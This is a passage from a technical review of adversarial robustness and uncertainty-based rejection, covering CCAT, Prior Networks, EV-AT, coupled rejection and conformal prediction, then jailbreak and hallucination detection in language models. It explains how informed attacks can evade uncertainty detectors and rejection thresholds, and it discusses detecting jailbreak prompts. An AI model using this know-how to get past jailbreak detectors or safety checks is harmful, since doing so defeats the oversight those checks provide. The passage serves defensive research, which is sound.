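Sournac and colleagues measured the share of inputs a network can answer if at most 5% of its answers are wrong. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the share was 26% for TRADES with weight perturbation, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. These networks were trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each training image. With a perfect uncertainty score, they could have answered about 53% to 58% of inputs.

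Under attack, uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones for IKL-AT, with an AUROC of 0.906. Sournac and colleagues' conclusion that it no longer does so in this setting is therefore too strong. However, an AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a 5% limit depends on the most confident answers. A fairly small number of confident mistakes is enough to force the network to reject most of its inputs.

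Their benchmark has no undefended network either, so it compares kinds of adversarial training only with each other. All of them are probably better than ordinary training. Feng and colleagues found that after ordinary training, rejecting CIFAR-10 inputs by entropy under PGD did far worse than rejecting them at random, whereas an AUROC of about 0.77 under PGD is well above chance. Adversarial training therefore seems to prevent the complete reversal that Feng and colleagues saw, although their test differed in that it mixed clean and attacked images and nearly all the attacks succeeded.

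### A stable score that separates nothing

If a network gave every image the same entropy, its uncertainty span would be zero and no attacker could change its score. The score would also be useless for detection, with an AUROC of 0.5.

Real networks show a milder version of this. Ledda and colleagues tested whether entropy could separate CIFAR-10 images from images outside its ten classes, which were MNIST digits and photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 ones. They ran the over-confidence attack on these outside images at a budget of 8. The table gives the AUROC for six robust networks, from the narrowest span to the widest.

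| Mean span on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Similar classes, no attack | Similar classes, attacked | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.347 | 67.7% | 0.816 | 0.651 | 0.602 | 0.541 |
| 0.374 | 70.7% | 0.836 | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.589 |
| 0.380 | 67.3% | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.668 | 0.599 |
| 0.555 | 66.1% | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| 0.560 | 66.6% | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
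| 0.920 | 63.9% | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

The three networks with the narrowest spans were the worst at recognising digits as foreign, even without an attack. The network with the widest span was the best by far, and it was still the best when the digits were attacked. With only six networks, the pattern could be due to other differences between them, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a narrow span makes a good detector.

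A wide span still leaves a network vulnerable. On the photographs of similar classes, the attack lowered the widest-span network's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.348, so outside images looked more familiar to it than real CIFAR-10 images. The other five networks fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. At a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, those five accepted between 51% and 60% of the outside photographs before the attack and between 69% and 78% after it. Ledda and colleagues contrast these results with undefended networks, where an attack with even a small budget can push the uncertainty of outside images below that of every normal image.

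Underconfidence by itself does not necessarily harm a detector, because the defender can move the threshold. In the two-label theory, if $\beta$ is the same for every input, all confidences shrink towards 0.5 by the same factor and their order stays the same. The order can change when some inputs are easier to attack than others. For example, an image with $z = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.3$ gets a confidence of 0.68, while one with $z = 0.85$ and $\beta = 0.05$ gets about 0.82. The network is less confident about the image with the clearer label. This is sensible during an attack, because that image is easier to attack, but without an attack it leads the network to reject the wrong image.

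The type of adversarial training may matter too. TRADES and its relatives penalise the difference between a network's predictions on a clean image and on its attacked copy. In the benchmark of Sournac and colleagues, all four of these methods had a lower AUROC than both versions of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The penalty should make the score harder for an attack to change, but it may also remove some of the difference that a detector relies on. This idea is untested, and it doesn't explain why there was no such gap under PGD.

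Neither group tested the attack that matters most for a detector, one that seeks both a wrong label and low uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues ran AutoAttack and PGD with only a wrong label as the goal. Ledda and colleagues used an over-confidence attack that keeps the label the network already gives. Their experiment with outside images comes closest, because any confident answer to those images is wrong. Running a two-stage attack such as PGD+ on the same robust networks would show how many confident mistakes an informed attacker can cause.

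### Entropy is not disagreement

Both groups measured uncertainty mainly by the entropy of predictions from networks with a single set of weights. Such a network has no weight draws that could disagree, so its mutual information is always zero. Ledda and colleagues say they left out model uncertainty because nearly all publicly available robust networks are of this kind. Their theory also leaves it out, since unlimited data would remove all doubt about the network's predictions.

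The protection they describe may not carry over to detectors based on weight noise or dropout. Adversarial training makes it harder for an attacker to suppress mutual information through a very confident average prediction, because it keeps the entropy from falling so low. But high entropy doesn't guarantee that the weight draws disagree. If every draw gives the wrong label a probability of 0.77, total entropy is 0.54 nats and mutual information is zero. An entropy detector might flag that input, but a detector based on disagreement would miss it.

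## Training objectives that aim at robustness and uncertainty at once

The usual adversarial training loss doesn't specify how uncertain a network should be when an attack succeeds. Several groups have added such a requirement to the loss, but their requirements differ. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training and Prior Networks train the network to give uncertain predictions on attacked images, so that a threshold can reject them. EV-AT, which Sournac and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, instead trains the network to give almost the same output, with the same uncertainty, before and after an attack.

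### Scoring a system that can reject

A network that is unsure about every attacked image may have poor robust accuracy and still be safe to use, because it rejects most of its wrong answers. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore count an attack as successful only if it changes the answer and also escapes rejection. For $N$ attacked inputs $x_i'$, an uncertainty score $u$ and a threshold $T$, the joint success rate is

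$$\text{JSR}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the answer changes and } u(x_i') < T\big]$$

Suppose 40% of attacks on one system change its answer and 25% of those escape rejection, for a joint success rate of $0.40 \times 0.25 = 10\%$. If 95% of attacks on a second system change its answer but only 10% of those escape, its joint success rate is 9.5%. The two systems are about equally safe, although the first has a much better classifier and the second a much better detector.

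An attacker can also cause fewer wrong answers but get more of them accepted. In the system with a joint success rate of 10%, an attack that focuses more on lowering the uncertainty might change only 30% of answers but escape detection in 60% of those cases, for a joint success rate of 18%. A developer therefore has to look for the attack with the highest joint success rate, which may not be the one that changes the most answers. The share $W$ in Addepalli and colleagues' experiments is a stricter measure of this kind, because an image counts against the defence if any of several attacks gets a wrong answer accepted.

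A system that rejects every input has a joint success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the share of clean inputs rejected at the same threshold. Malinin and Gales report the joint success rate at the threshold where these two numbers are equal. If every attack changes the answer and attacked inputs have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as clean ones, both numbers are 50%. A joint success rate of 25% at this threshold means the system also rejects a quarter of its clean inputs, which few users would accept.

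The measure also doesn't count attacks meant to get inputs rejected. In Ledda and colleagues' example, an attacker overloads a hospital with uncertain cases. A developer worried about such attacks has to measure forced rejections separately.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give confident, correct answers everywhere in the epsilon ball but doesn't constrain its answers outside it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) suspect that a network cannot sensibly extend high confidence beyond the ball, which would explain why adversarial inputs often lie just outside it. Low confidence is easier to extend because it is a reasonable response to almost any unfamiliar input.

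CCAT changes two parts of adversarial training. The attack looks for the most confident wrong answer, which is what an attacker needs to get past a confidence threshold:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

where $f_k$ is the probability of label $k$. The training target for the attacked image then depends on how far the attack moved it. With $K$ labels, the target is

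$$\tilde y = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

where $\text{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the correct label. The loss is the usual cross-entropy against $\tilde y$. Half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, so the network still learns to classify. With ten labels and $\rho = 10$, a value that Stutz and colleagues use, the target falls to even odds very quickly:

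| Size of the change, as a share of the budget | Target for the correct label | Target for each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Once a perturbation exceeds about half the budget, the training loss is almost no lower when the network ranks the correct label first. Its robust accuracy without rejection should therefore be low, since an attacker can change the predicted label by slightly shifting a nearly uniform distribution. The rejection threshold has to provide nearly all the protection. LiBRe similarly trains copies of its last layers to disagree on randomly perturbed images, but CCAT trains on the worst perturbations its attack can find.

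In return, CCAT should lose less clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues prove this for a toy problem with two possible inputs, 0 and $\epsilon$, with different labels. Suppose 60% of the data is at 0 with label A and 40% is at $\epsilon$ with label B. Ordinary adversarial training, half on clean and half on attacked inputs, moves each input to the other's position but keeps its label. At $\epsilon$, label A then has weight 0.6 and label B has 0.4, so the network learns to predict A at both points and misclassifies 40% of clean data. CCAT splits the weight of the moved inputs equally between the labels. At $\epsilon$, B then has weight $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$ and A has 0.3, so the network classifies both clean inputs correctly.

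The proof is about clean accuracy and can't show that the network resists attacks, because in this problem a change within the budget turns one genuine input into another with a different true label. Stutz and colleagues' evaluation is more useful evidence. Every attack in it tried to make a wrong answer as confident as possible. For each way of measuring the size of a change, they used seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each image. They set the threshold so that the network rejected at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly.

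Stutz and colleagues report that CCAT, trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, was more robust than ordinary adversarial training against larger $L_\infty$ changes and against $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ attacks. It was also more accurate on clean inputs. The attacks directly targeted the rejection rule, which made this a much harder test than most detectors in the earlier sections faced.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that CCAT sets the probability of the *true* label during training, but the rejection rule uses the probability of the *predicted* label. These labels differ whenever the network is wrong. A uniform target fixes the probabilities of all labels, though, so the objection matters mainly for attacked images on which the network has not learned the target. CCAT also makes it easy for an attacker to get a correctly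 classified image rejected, because the attacker only has to make a kind of change that the network has learned to respond to with low confidence.

### Prior Networks

On strongly attacked images, CCAT no longer predicts the correct label, while a Prior Network still ranks it first and represents uncertainty separately. To do this, the Prior Network must output more information than a single list of probabilities.

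A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities, set by one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each label. Its average list is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_c$, and the lists cluster more closely around this average as $\alpha_0$ grows. AEGIS used the same quantities to represent amounts of evidence. A Prior Network outputs the $\alpha_c$ directly, so a single run imitates an ensemble whose members each give a list of probabilities. Malinin and Gales compute the imitated ensemble's mutual information from a formula, without sampling any weights. This mutual information measures how widely the network has learned to spread its lists, whereas a Bayesian network's mutual information measures how much the predictions of equally good weights differ.

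Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, train the network on clean images $x$ and attacked images $x'$ with the loss

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{clean}})\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x'))\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The developer sets both targets by hand. For a clean image, the target is 101 for the correct label and 1 for every other label. For an attacked image, it is 2 for the correct label and 1 for every other label. With ten labels, the correct label has an average probability of 0.92 in the clean target and 0.18 in the adversarial one, where each wrong label has 0.09. Mutual information is 0.035 nats for the clean target and 0.343 for the adversarial one. A network that met both targets would classify attacked images correctly and give them about ten times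 as much uncertainty as clean images.

The divergence is called "reverse" because the network's output comes first and the target second. The order matters when an image is ambiguous. If an image is equally likely to be A or B, its target is (101, 1) half of the time and (1, 101) the other half. In the forward order, the network has to cover both targets with one distribution, so it spreads out widely, as it would for an unfamiliar image. In the reverse order, the best output is the average of the targets, (51, 51), which is a sharp distribution around even odds, so mutual information stays low for images that are ambiguous but harmless. The reverse order also had a lower classification error on CIFAR-10, at 7.5% compared with 14.7% for the forward order and 8.0% for an ordinary network.

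Unlike CCAT, this loss still trains the model for robust accuracy without rejection. Malinin and Gales show that it is roughly the ordinary classification loss multiplied by the extra weight on the correct label (100 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones), plus a term that controls the spread. On CIFAR-10 they set $\gamma$ to 30, so the correct label on an attacked image counts about 30% as much as on a clean one.

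Their 2018 experiments give some idea of the effect, although those networks used the forward order. An attack designed to evade detection made an ordinary network output the attacker's chosen label nearly 100% of the time. It succeeded about 40% of the time against a Prior Network trained partly on FGSM images, and 45% of the time against one trained without attacked images. These figures count only attacks that produced the chosen label, so the share of all wrong answers may be higher.

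The same experiments included attackers who didn't know about the detector. Ten-step attacks had joint success rates above 90% against detectors based on an ordinary network's entropy or on dropout. A rate above 50% means that the network was more certain about attacked images than clean ones, as other groups found under BIM and PGD. The Prior Network trained on FGSM images kept the rate to 15% or less.

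To test informed attackers, the 2019 experiments used an attack that swaps the probabilities of the network's two most likely labels. The swap doesn't change the entropy of the prediction, so a successful attack leaves the total uncertainty unchanged. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 30, the joint success rate after 1,000 steps was 25% against the Prior Network and 50% against an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and dropout versions of both. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Attacks built using a separately trained copy of the network failed completely.

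The 25% warrants caution because the adversarial training used only FGSM images, which makes that network a weak comparison for a PGD-style attack with a large budget. The attack also ignored $\alpha_0$, although mutual information depends on it. Malinin and Gales tried a version that took $\alpha_0$ into account, but it was harder to optimise and changed fewer answers, so they left it out of the main results. A version of PGD+ that lowers mutual information instead of entropy might do better. Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks take much more computation.

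### How EV-AT works

EV-AT, short for evidential adversarial training, also has a Dirichlet output, but it doesn't ask for extra uncertainty on attacked images. Sournac and colleagues want a harmless change to leave both the answer and the decision to accept it as they were. The method has four steps:

1. As in AEGIS, the network turns each image into amounts of evidence, here one for each label. These give the Dirichlet numbers $\alpha_c$, with sum $S$, and the predicted probabilities $\alpha_c/S$.
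2. A loss on the clean image rewards evidence for the correct label and penalises evidence for wrong ones.
3. An attack looks for the allowed change that moves the logarithms $\eta_c = \ln \alpha_c$ as far as possible from their clean values. It uses PGD but ignores the label.
4. An alignment term penalises the distance that the attack achieved.

The clean loss in the second step is

$$L_{\text{EV}} = -\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{S} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

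where $\tilde\alpha$ is $\alpha$ without the evidence for the correct label. The opening term is ordinary cross-entropy on the predicted probabilities, so the novelty in this version is the penalty. (The supplement's list of settings names a slightly different opening term, the expected log loss, which also rewards a larger total amount of evidence.) With $D$ for the distance between the two sets of logarithms, the full objective is

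$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\eta(x),\, \eta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

It has the same structure as TRADES. Sournac and colleagues take $D$ from IKL-AT and add adversarial weight perturbation.

They use logarithms because limiting the change in $\eta$ also limits the change in the probabilities and the entropy. If no $\eta_c$ moves by more than $r$, then each $\alpha_c$ and the sum $S$ change by a factor of at most $e^{r}$, and each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2r}$. With $r = 0.1$, a probability of 0.60 must stay between 0.49 and 0.73. Small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in entropy, so the decision to accept or reject can change only for images near the threshold. The guarantee holds only when the drift stays within $r$. Training makes the drift small on average but doesn't enforce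 any particular $r$ on new images.

### What EV-AT achieved

The strongest existing method in the benchmark was TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (TRADES-AWP). Compared with TRADES-AWP, EV-AT raised accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84% and lowered AUGRC, a measure of selective-classification error, from 7.68 to 6.52. These figures are averages over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images and over four augmentations. EV-AT also took a third less time to train and needs only one run of the network per image.

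EV-AT's gain in accuracy over TRADES-AWP was mostly on clean images. With basic augmentation, EV-AT had 88.2% clean accuracy and TRADES-AWP had 84.9%, but under AutoAttack EV-AT had 55.4% and TRADES-AWP had 55.9%. With two other augmentations, their accuracy under attack also differed by no more than half a point. TRADES-AWP did much worse than EV-AT only with AugMix, where TRADES-AWP's results varied by about three points between runs.

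The uncertainty score did improve under AutoAttack. With basic augmentation, EV-AT made slightly more mistakes than TRADES-AWP but had a lower AUGRC (10.70 against 11.26), so it must have ranked its mistakes better. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.970, compared with 0.939 for TRADES-AWP. Under 100-step PGD, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.791 and 0.782. On CIFAR-100 with the smaller ResNet-18, EV-AT had a clearer advantage over plain adversarial training, with 0.801 against 0.759 under 20-step PGD.

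The claim that EV-AT beats everything before it does not hold in every test. With the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a slightly lower average AUGRC than EV-AT with two of the four augmentations. Some of EV-AT's advantage also came from the choice of score. Sournac and colleagues describe entropy as EV-AT's score, but EV-AT did worse in a supplementary test that applied entropy to every method than in the main results, so the main results apparently used a different score. With one of the augmentations and PGD as the attack, EV-AT's average AUGRC was 7.99 with entropy and 7.71 in the main results, against 8.49 for TRADES-AWP, so about a third of the advantage came from the score.

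Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using AugMix and AutoAttack:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full EV-AT | 71.51% | 6.67 |
| No alignment term | 20.11% | 37.67 |
| No weight perturbation | 68.46% | 8.21 |
| Cross-entropy in place of the evidential loss | 69.56% | 7.88 |
| Alignment of $\alpha$ instead of its logarithm | 67.32% | 10.26 |
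| Alignment of the probabilities instead | 64.64% | 10.43 |
| Attack on the label instead of the evidence | 71.26% | 6.38 |

Alignment is the only part of the loss that uses attacked images, so removing it removes adversarial training altogether, and the resulting accuracy of 0.96% under attack is expected. The fall in accuracy on *clean* images to 39.25% is harder to explain, since ordinary training reaches about 95%. Something else must have gone wrong in that run, perhaps because weight perturbation and the other settings suited the full method but not the version without alignment.

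Of the smaller changes, the evidential loss and the logarithms both helped. Attacking the evidence did not clearly help, because an ordinary attack on the label gave almost the same accuracy and a better AUGRC.

### Whether alignment makes wrong answers uncertain

Sournac and colleagues describe alignment in two ways that seem to conflict. In their theory, alignment keeps the accept-or-reject decision the same under attack, but an illustration of the method shows attacked images moving towards higher entropy, where the system rejects them. If alignment only made outputs stable, it would not make wrong answers more uncertain.

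An example with two labels, A and B, shows how both can happen. Suppose the correct label is A and, after training, no attack can change the network's output log-odds, $\ln\big(p_A/p_B\big)$, by more than 2.5.

| Probability of A on the clean image | Answer after the strongest attack | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | B, with probability 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | B, with probability 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

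In the top row, the network starts out confident, so the attack uses nearly all of its range to reach the decision boundary. The wrong answer is very uncertain, so a threshold of 0.5 nats would reject it. In the bottom row, the network starts near the boundary, and the same attack produces a fairly confident wrong answer that the threshold accepts, even though the system would have rejected the clean image.

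So alignment can make wrong answers uncertain, but only as a side effect and only for images that the network originally classified correctly and with confidence. If the network is confidently wrong about a clean image, alignment preserves the mistake. An attacker who can choose which images to alter would pick ones near the boundary. Reducing the range from 2.5 to 1 would protect the 0.60 image too, since the wrong answer would then have a probability of only 0.64 and an entropy of 0.65. How well the defence works therefore depends on how small the drift is on new images, which is the same generalisation problem that limits ordinary adversarial training.

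An attack aimed at the rejection rule would test this, but Sournac and colleagues don't report one. Their supplement varies the number of PGD steps, the distance measure, the perturbation budget and the dataset, but the evaluation attacks target only the label. The attack used in training is no substitute, because it maximises the change in the evidence, which may make the network less confident instead of more. Stutz and colleagues' attack, which maximises the confidence of a wrong answer, would be a natural choice and take little extra work. EV-AT's joint success rate against an informed attacker is still unknown.

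### Coupled rejection

Pang and colleagues leave the classifier's training mostly unchanged and train a second output to predict when the classifier is wrong. They start from the probability of the *true* label under the network, which they call true confidence. Ordinary confidence is the probability of the predicted label. When it is above 0.5, true confidence is above 0.5 if the prediction is right and below 0.5 if it is wrong, because the probabilities sum to 1.

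Computing true confidence requires the label, but it shows how much a better rejection score could improve accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 53.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Pang and colleagues rejected images by ordinary confidence, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correctly classified images, accuracy on the rest was 57.2%, compared with 88.8% when they used true confidence.

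To estimate true confidence, a small extra network takes the classifier's features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the ordinary confidence by $A(x)$ gives the rectified confidence. Training pushes the rectified confidence towards the true confidence on attacked images, so $A(x)$ should be 1 when the answer is right and close to 0 when the classifier is confidently wrong. The system accepts an answer only if both the ordinary and rectified confidences are high enough.

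Pang and colleagues prove that the pair separates right answers from wrong ones if $A$ is accurate enough. Let $A^*$ be the ideal value of $A$, and suppose $|A - A^*| \le \xi/2$ for some $\xi$ below 1. The proof covers answers whose confidence $c$ is above $1/(2-\xi)$. For a right answer, $A^* = 1$, so the rectified confidence is at least $c(1-\xi/2)$, which is more than 0.5. For a wrong answer, the true label has probability at most $1-c$, so the rectified confidence is at most $1 - c + c\,\xi/2$, which is less than 0.5.

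The proof is correct, but it assumes that $A$ is accurate, which is most of what a defender needs to establish. Suppose an attack produces a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9. The ideal $A^*$ is then at most 0.11. If the attack also raises $A$ to 0.8, the rectified confidence is 0.72 and the system accepts the answer. The theorem doesn't apply because $A$ is no longer accurate. Pang and colleagues argue that learning an accurate $A$ may be easier than learning a robust classifier, and they report improvements under several attacks, including adaptive ones. Tramèr's result, which they cite, is a reason to expect the two problems to be similarly hard.

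### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate. For example, suppose a network gives the true label a probability of at least 0.20 on 90% of held-out clean images. The set of all labels with a probability of at least 0.20 will then contain the true label for about 90% of new images from the same source.

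Attacked images don't come from the same source, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attack that lowers the true label's probability from 0.30 to 0.15 removes that label from the set. Sournac and colleagues note that conformal methods may become unreliable under attack and that other researchers have developed robust versions. One way to restore the guarantee is to lower the cut-off to allow for the worst attack. If no change within the budget can lower the true label's probability by more than 0.15, a cut-off of 0.05 again includes that label 90% of the time. This makes the sets larger, but adversarial training should help keep them small by reducing how far an attack can move the probabilities.

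A system could treat a prediction set with one label as an answer and any other set as a rejection. An attack then succeeds only if the set contains a single wrong label, so the true label must be missing. If the sets are guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time even under attack, this can happen for at most about 10% of inputs on average, so the guarantee also limits the joint success rate. The limit depends on a proven bound on how far an attack can move the probabilities. PGD can't supply this bound, because a stronger attack may move them further.

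## Whether the results carry over to language models

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers that choose one label from a fixed list, tested against attackers who change pixel values within a set limit. Language models read and write text, and the attack their developers worry about most is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its safety training would normally lead it to refuse. Researchers have tried noise and uncertainty scores on language models too, but the method closest to weight noise detects false answers rather than attacks.

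### What changes with text

An attacker can change a pixel by one level out of 255, but text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can only be swapped, added or deleted whole. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so gradients still exist, but a small step along a gradient usually produces an embedding that matches no real token. Attackers therefore search through replacements over many rounds. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* that defences adding Gaussian noise to the input have the same problem. Adding noise to the weights avoids this problem because the weights are continuous.

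There is no agreed perturbation budget either. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives a general definition of the worst change an attacker can cause:

$$\max_{\tilde x \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and $d_{\text{out}}$ measures how much two outputs differ. For an image classifier, $C(x)$ is the epsilon ball and $d_{\text{out}}$ only has to compare two labels. For a chatbot, the researcher has to invent both. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), even a small difference in the rules, such as how many tokens the attacker may change, can make evaluation results differ considerably. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks and defences for language models, argues that the field's problems have become less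 clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

Counting changed tokens doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked people to relabel reviews that a word-substitution attack had altered. About 60% of the reviews their detector missed had changed sentiment, in one case because the attack had replaced "bright" with "bad". The classifier's new label was right for those reviews, so there was no successful attack to detect.

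Long outputs cause another problem because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the distribution over groups. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that this method becomes less effective as answers get longer, because it ignores how similar the answers are within and between groups.

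The most important difference for a detector is that a successful jailbreak need not produce a mistake. The model may accurately answer a request it should have refused, and every weight draw may produce the same answer. A score based on disagreement about the content would then be low. Any instability would be in the choice between answering and refusing.

### Dropout on text classifiers

The closest test of Bayesian-style weights on adversarial text uses classifiers rather than models that generate text. Yin and colleagues trained the language networks BERT and RoBERTa for tasks such as judging sentiment, and combined two scores to detect adversarial text. The first is the variance of the output probabilities over ten runs with dropout. The second is how much probability the original label loses when the network runs with dropout off on copies of the text with random tokens masked.

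As with images, attacks that stop as soon as the label flips are easier to detect, so the researchers also continued the attacks until the network gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one task). On sentiment data with BERT, continuing the attacks reduced the share caught using confidence alone from 64.0% to 31.2%, at a false positive rate of 10%. The share caught by the combined detector fell only from 67.1% to 62.0%.

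This is a better result than dropout variance had on CIFAR-10, where the variance rose for only 4% of images once the attack continued past the boundary. But the masked copies account for part of the improvement. On news topics, masking alone had an AUROC of 0.983 and dropout alone had 0.945. Dropout did better on a task that compares two sentences (0.891 against 0.856). Also, a probability of 0.9 is not very extreme, and none of these attacks was designed to lower either score.

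### Noise while a language model writes

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, add noise inside a language model to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. Their method resembles Monte Carlo Noise Injection, except that it needs no training:

1. Draw a list of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and a small limit such as 0.07.
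2. Add this list to the activations of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) in roughly the top third of the layers. Use the same list in all of those layers and for every token of the answer.
3. Let the model write an answer, choosing its tokens partly at random as usual.
4. Repeat until there are ten answers, with a new list each time, and compute the entropy of the final answers.

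Adding a constant to an activation has the same effect as changing a bias, one of the network's weights, so each answer comes from a slightly different model. The noise is the same in every layer because independent noise might cancel out. If seven of the ten answers to a sum are 3 and three are 4, the entropy is 0.61 nats.

Without random token sampling, each noisy copy gives only one answer. The entropy then comes entirely from disagreement between copies, so it equals the mutual information. Liu and colleagues found that this entropy was higher when the majority answer was wrong. Its correlation with the entropy from ordinary random sampling was only 0.58, so the two carry partly different information, and the full method uses both.

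The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones, without and with noise. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA is a set of factual questions.

| Model | GSM8K, no noise | GSM8K, noise | TriviaQA, no noise | TriviaQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 | 0.571 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.765 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 | 0.725 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
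| Mistral-7B | 0.759 | 0.785 | 0.759 | 0.778 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.740 | 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.734 | 0.751 |

The gain was between 0.02 and 0.07 on GSM8K and between 0 and 0.02 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits more because uncertainty accumulates as the model reasons over several steps. Noise didn't reduce accuracy in their GSM8K test with Llama-2-7B (24.1% with noise and 23.6% without).

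This is decent evidence that disagreement under weight noise can help detect false answers in language models, at least in small ones. But nobody had altered the questions to cause mistakes, so it isn't evidence about attacks. The method also can't catch a false answer on which all the noisy copies agree. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which combines other uncertainty signals from repeated answers, likewise reports that consistently confident hallucinations remain hard to identify.

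### Entropy across layers and positions

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of a jailbreak in how a model processes the prompt, before it writes anything. At each position in the prompt, they took the values in a middle layer and passed them directly to the model's output step, which turns them into probabilities for the next token. They computed the entropy of those probabilities and measured whether it tended to rise or fall along the prompt.

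An average loses this information. The sequences 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, 5, 3, 4 both have a mean of 3.5, but the first falls at every step and the second falls at only one of its three steps. Nikolenko and colleagues add that the average level depends on the model's vocabulary, size and training, so it doesn't transfer well from one model to another.

They tested three open models on three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of ordinary ones. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six pairings, except in the last row. "Share of steps" is the fraction at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma). Kendall's τ is a rank correlation between entropy and position.

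| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps, middle layer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ, middle layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy, middle layer | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Highest entropy, middle layer | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |
| Share of steps, borderline harmless prompts | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

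In the middle layer, the trend beat the mean on Llama and Gemma, and the share of steps beat it on all three models. But the case against a single overall figure is weaker than Nikolenko and colleagues suggest. In the last layer, mean entropy came close to the best trend score on two of the models, and on Gemma the highest entropy beat both trend scores. These figures come from an appendix that appears to count each score in whichever direction works better, which may inflate them.

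The last row is a bigger problem. The harmless prompts in this test, such as a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, sound like harmful requests, and they usually scored as more harmful than the harmful prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They leave a comparison with simple features such as length and topic to future work, so the trend may partly reflect those features.

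They also didn't check whether any of the harmful prompts got past a model's safety training, so the scores measure how well the method recognises harmful requests, not successful jailbreaks. They compared the method only with other summaries of entropy and didn't test it against an adaptive attack. The entropy comes from a single set of weights, and they don't claim it measures model uncertainty.

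### Noise that brings back a refusal

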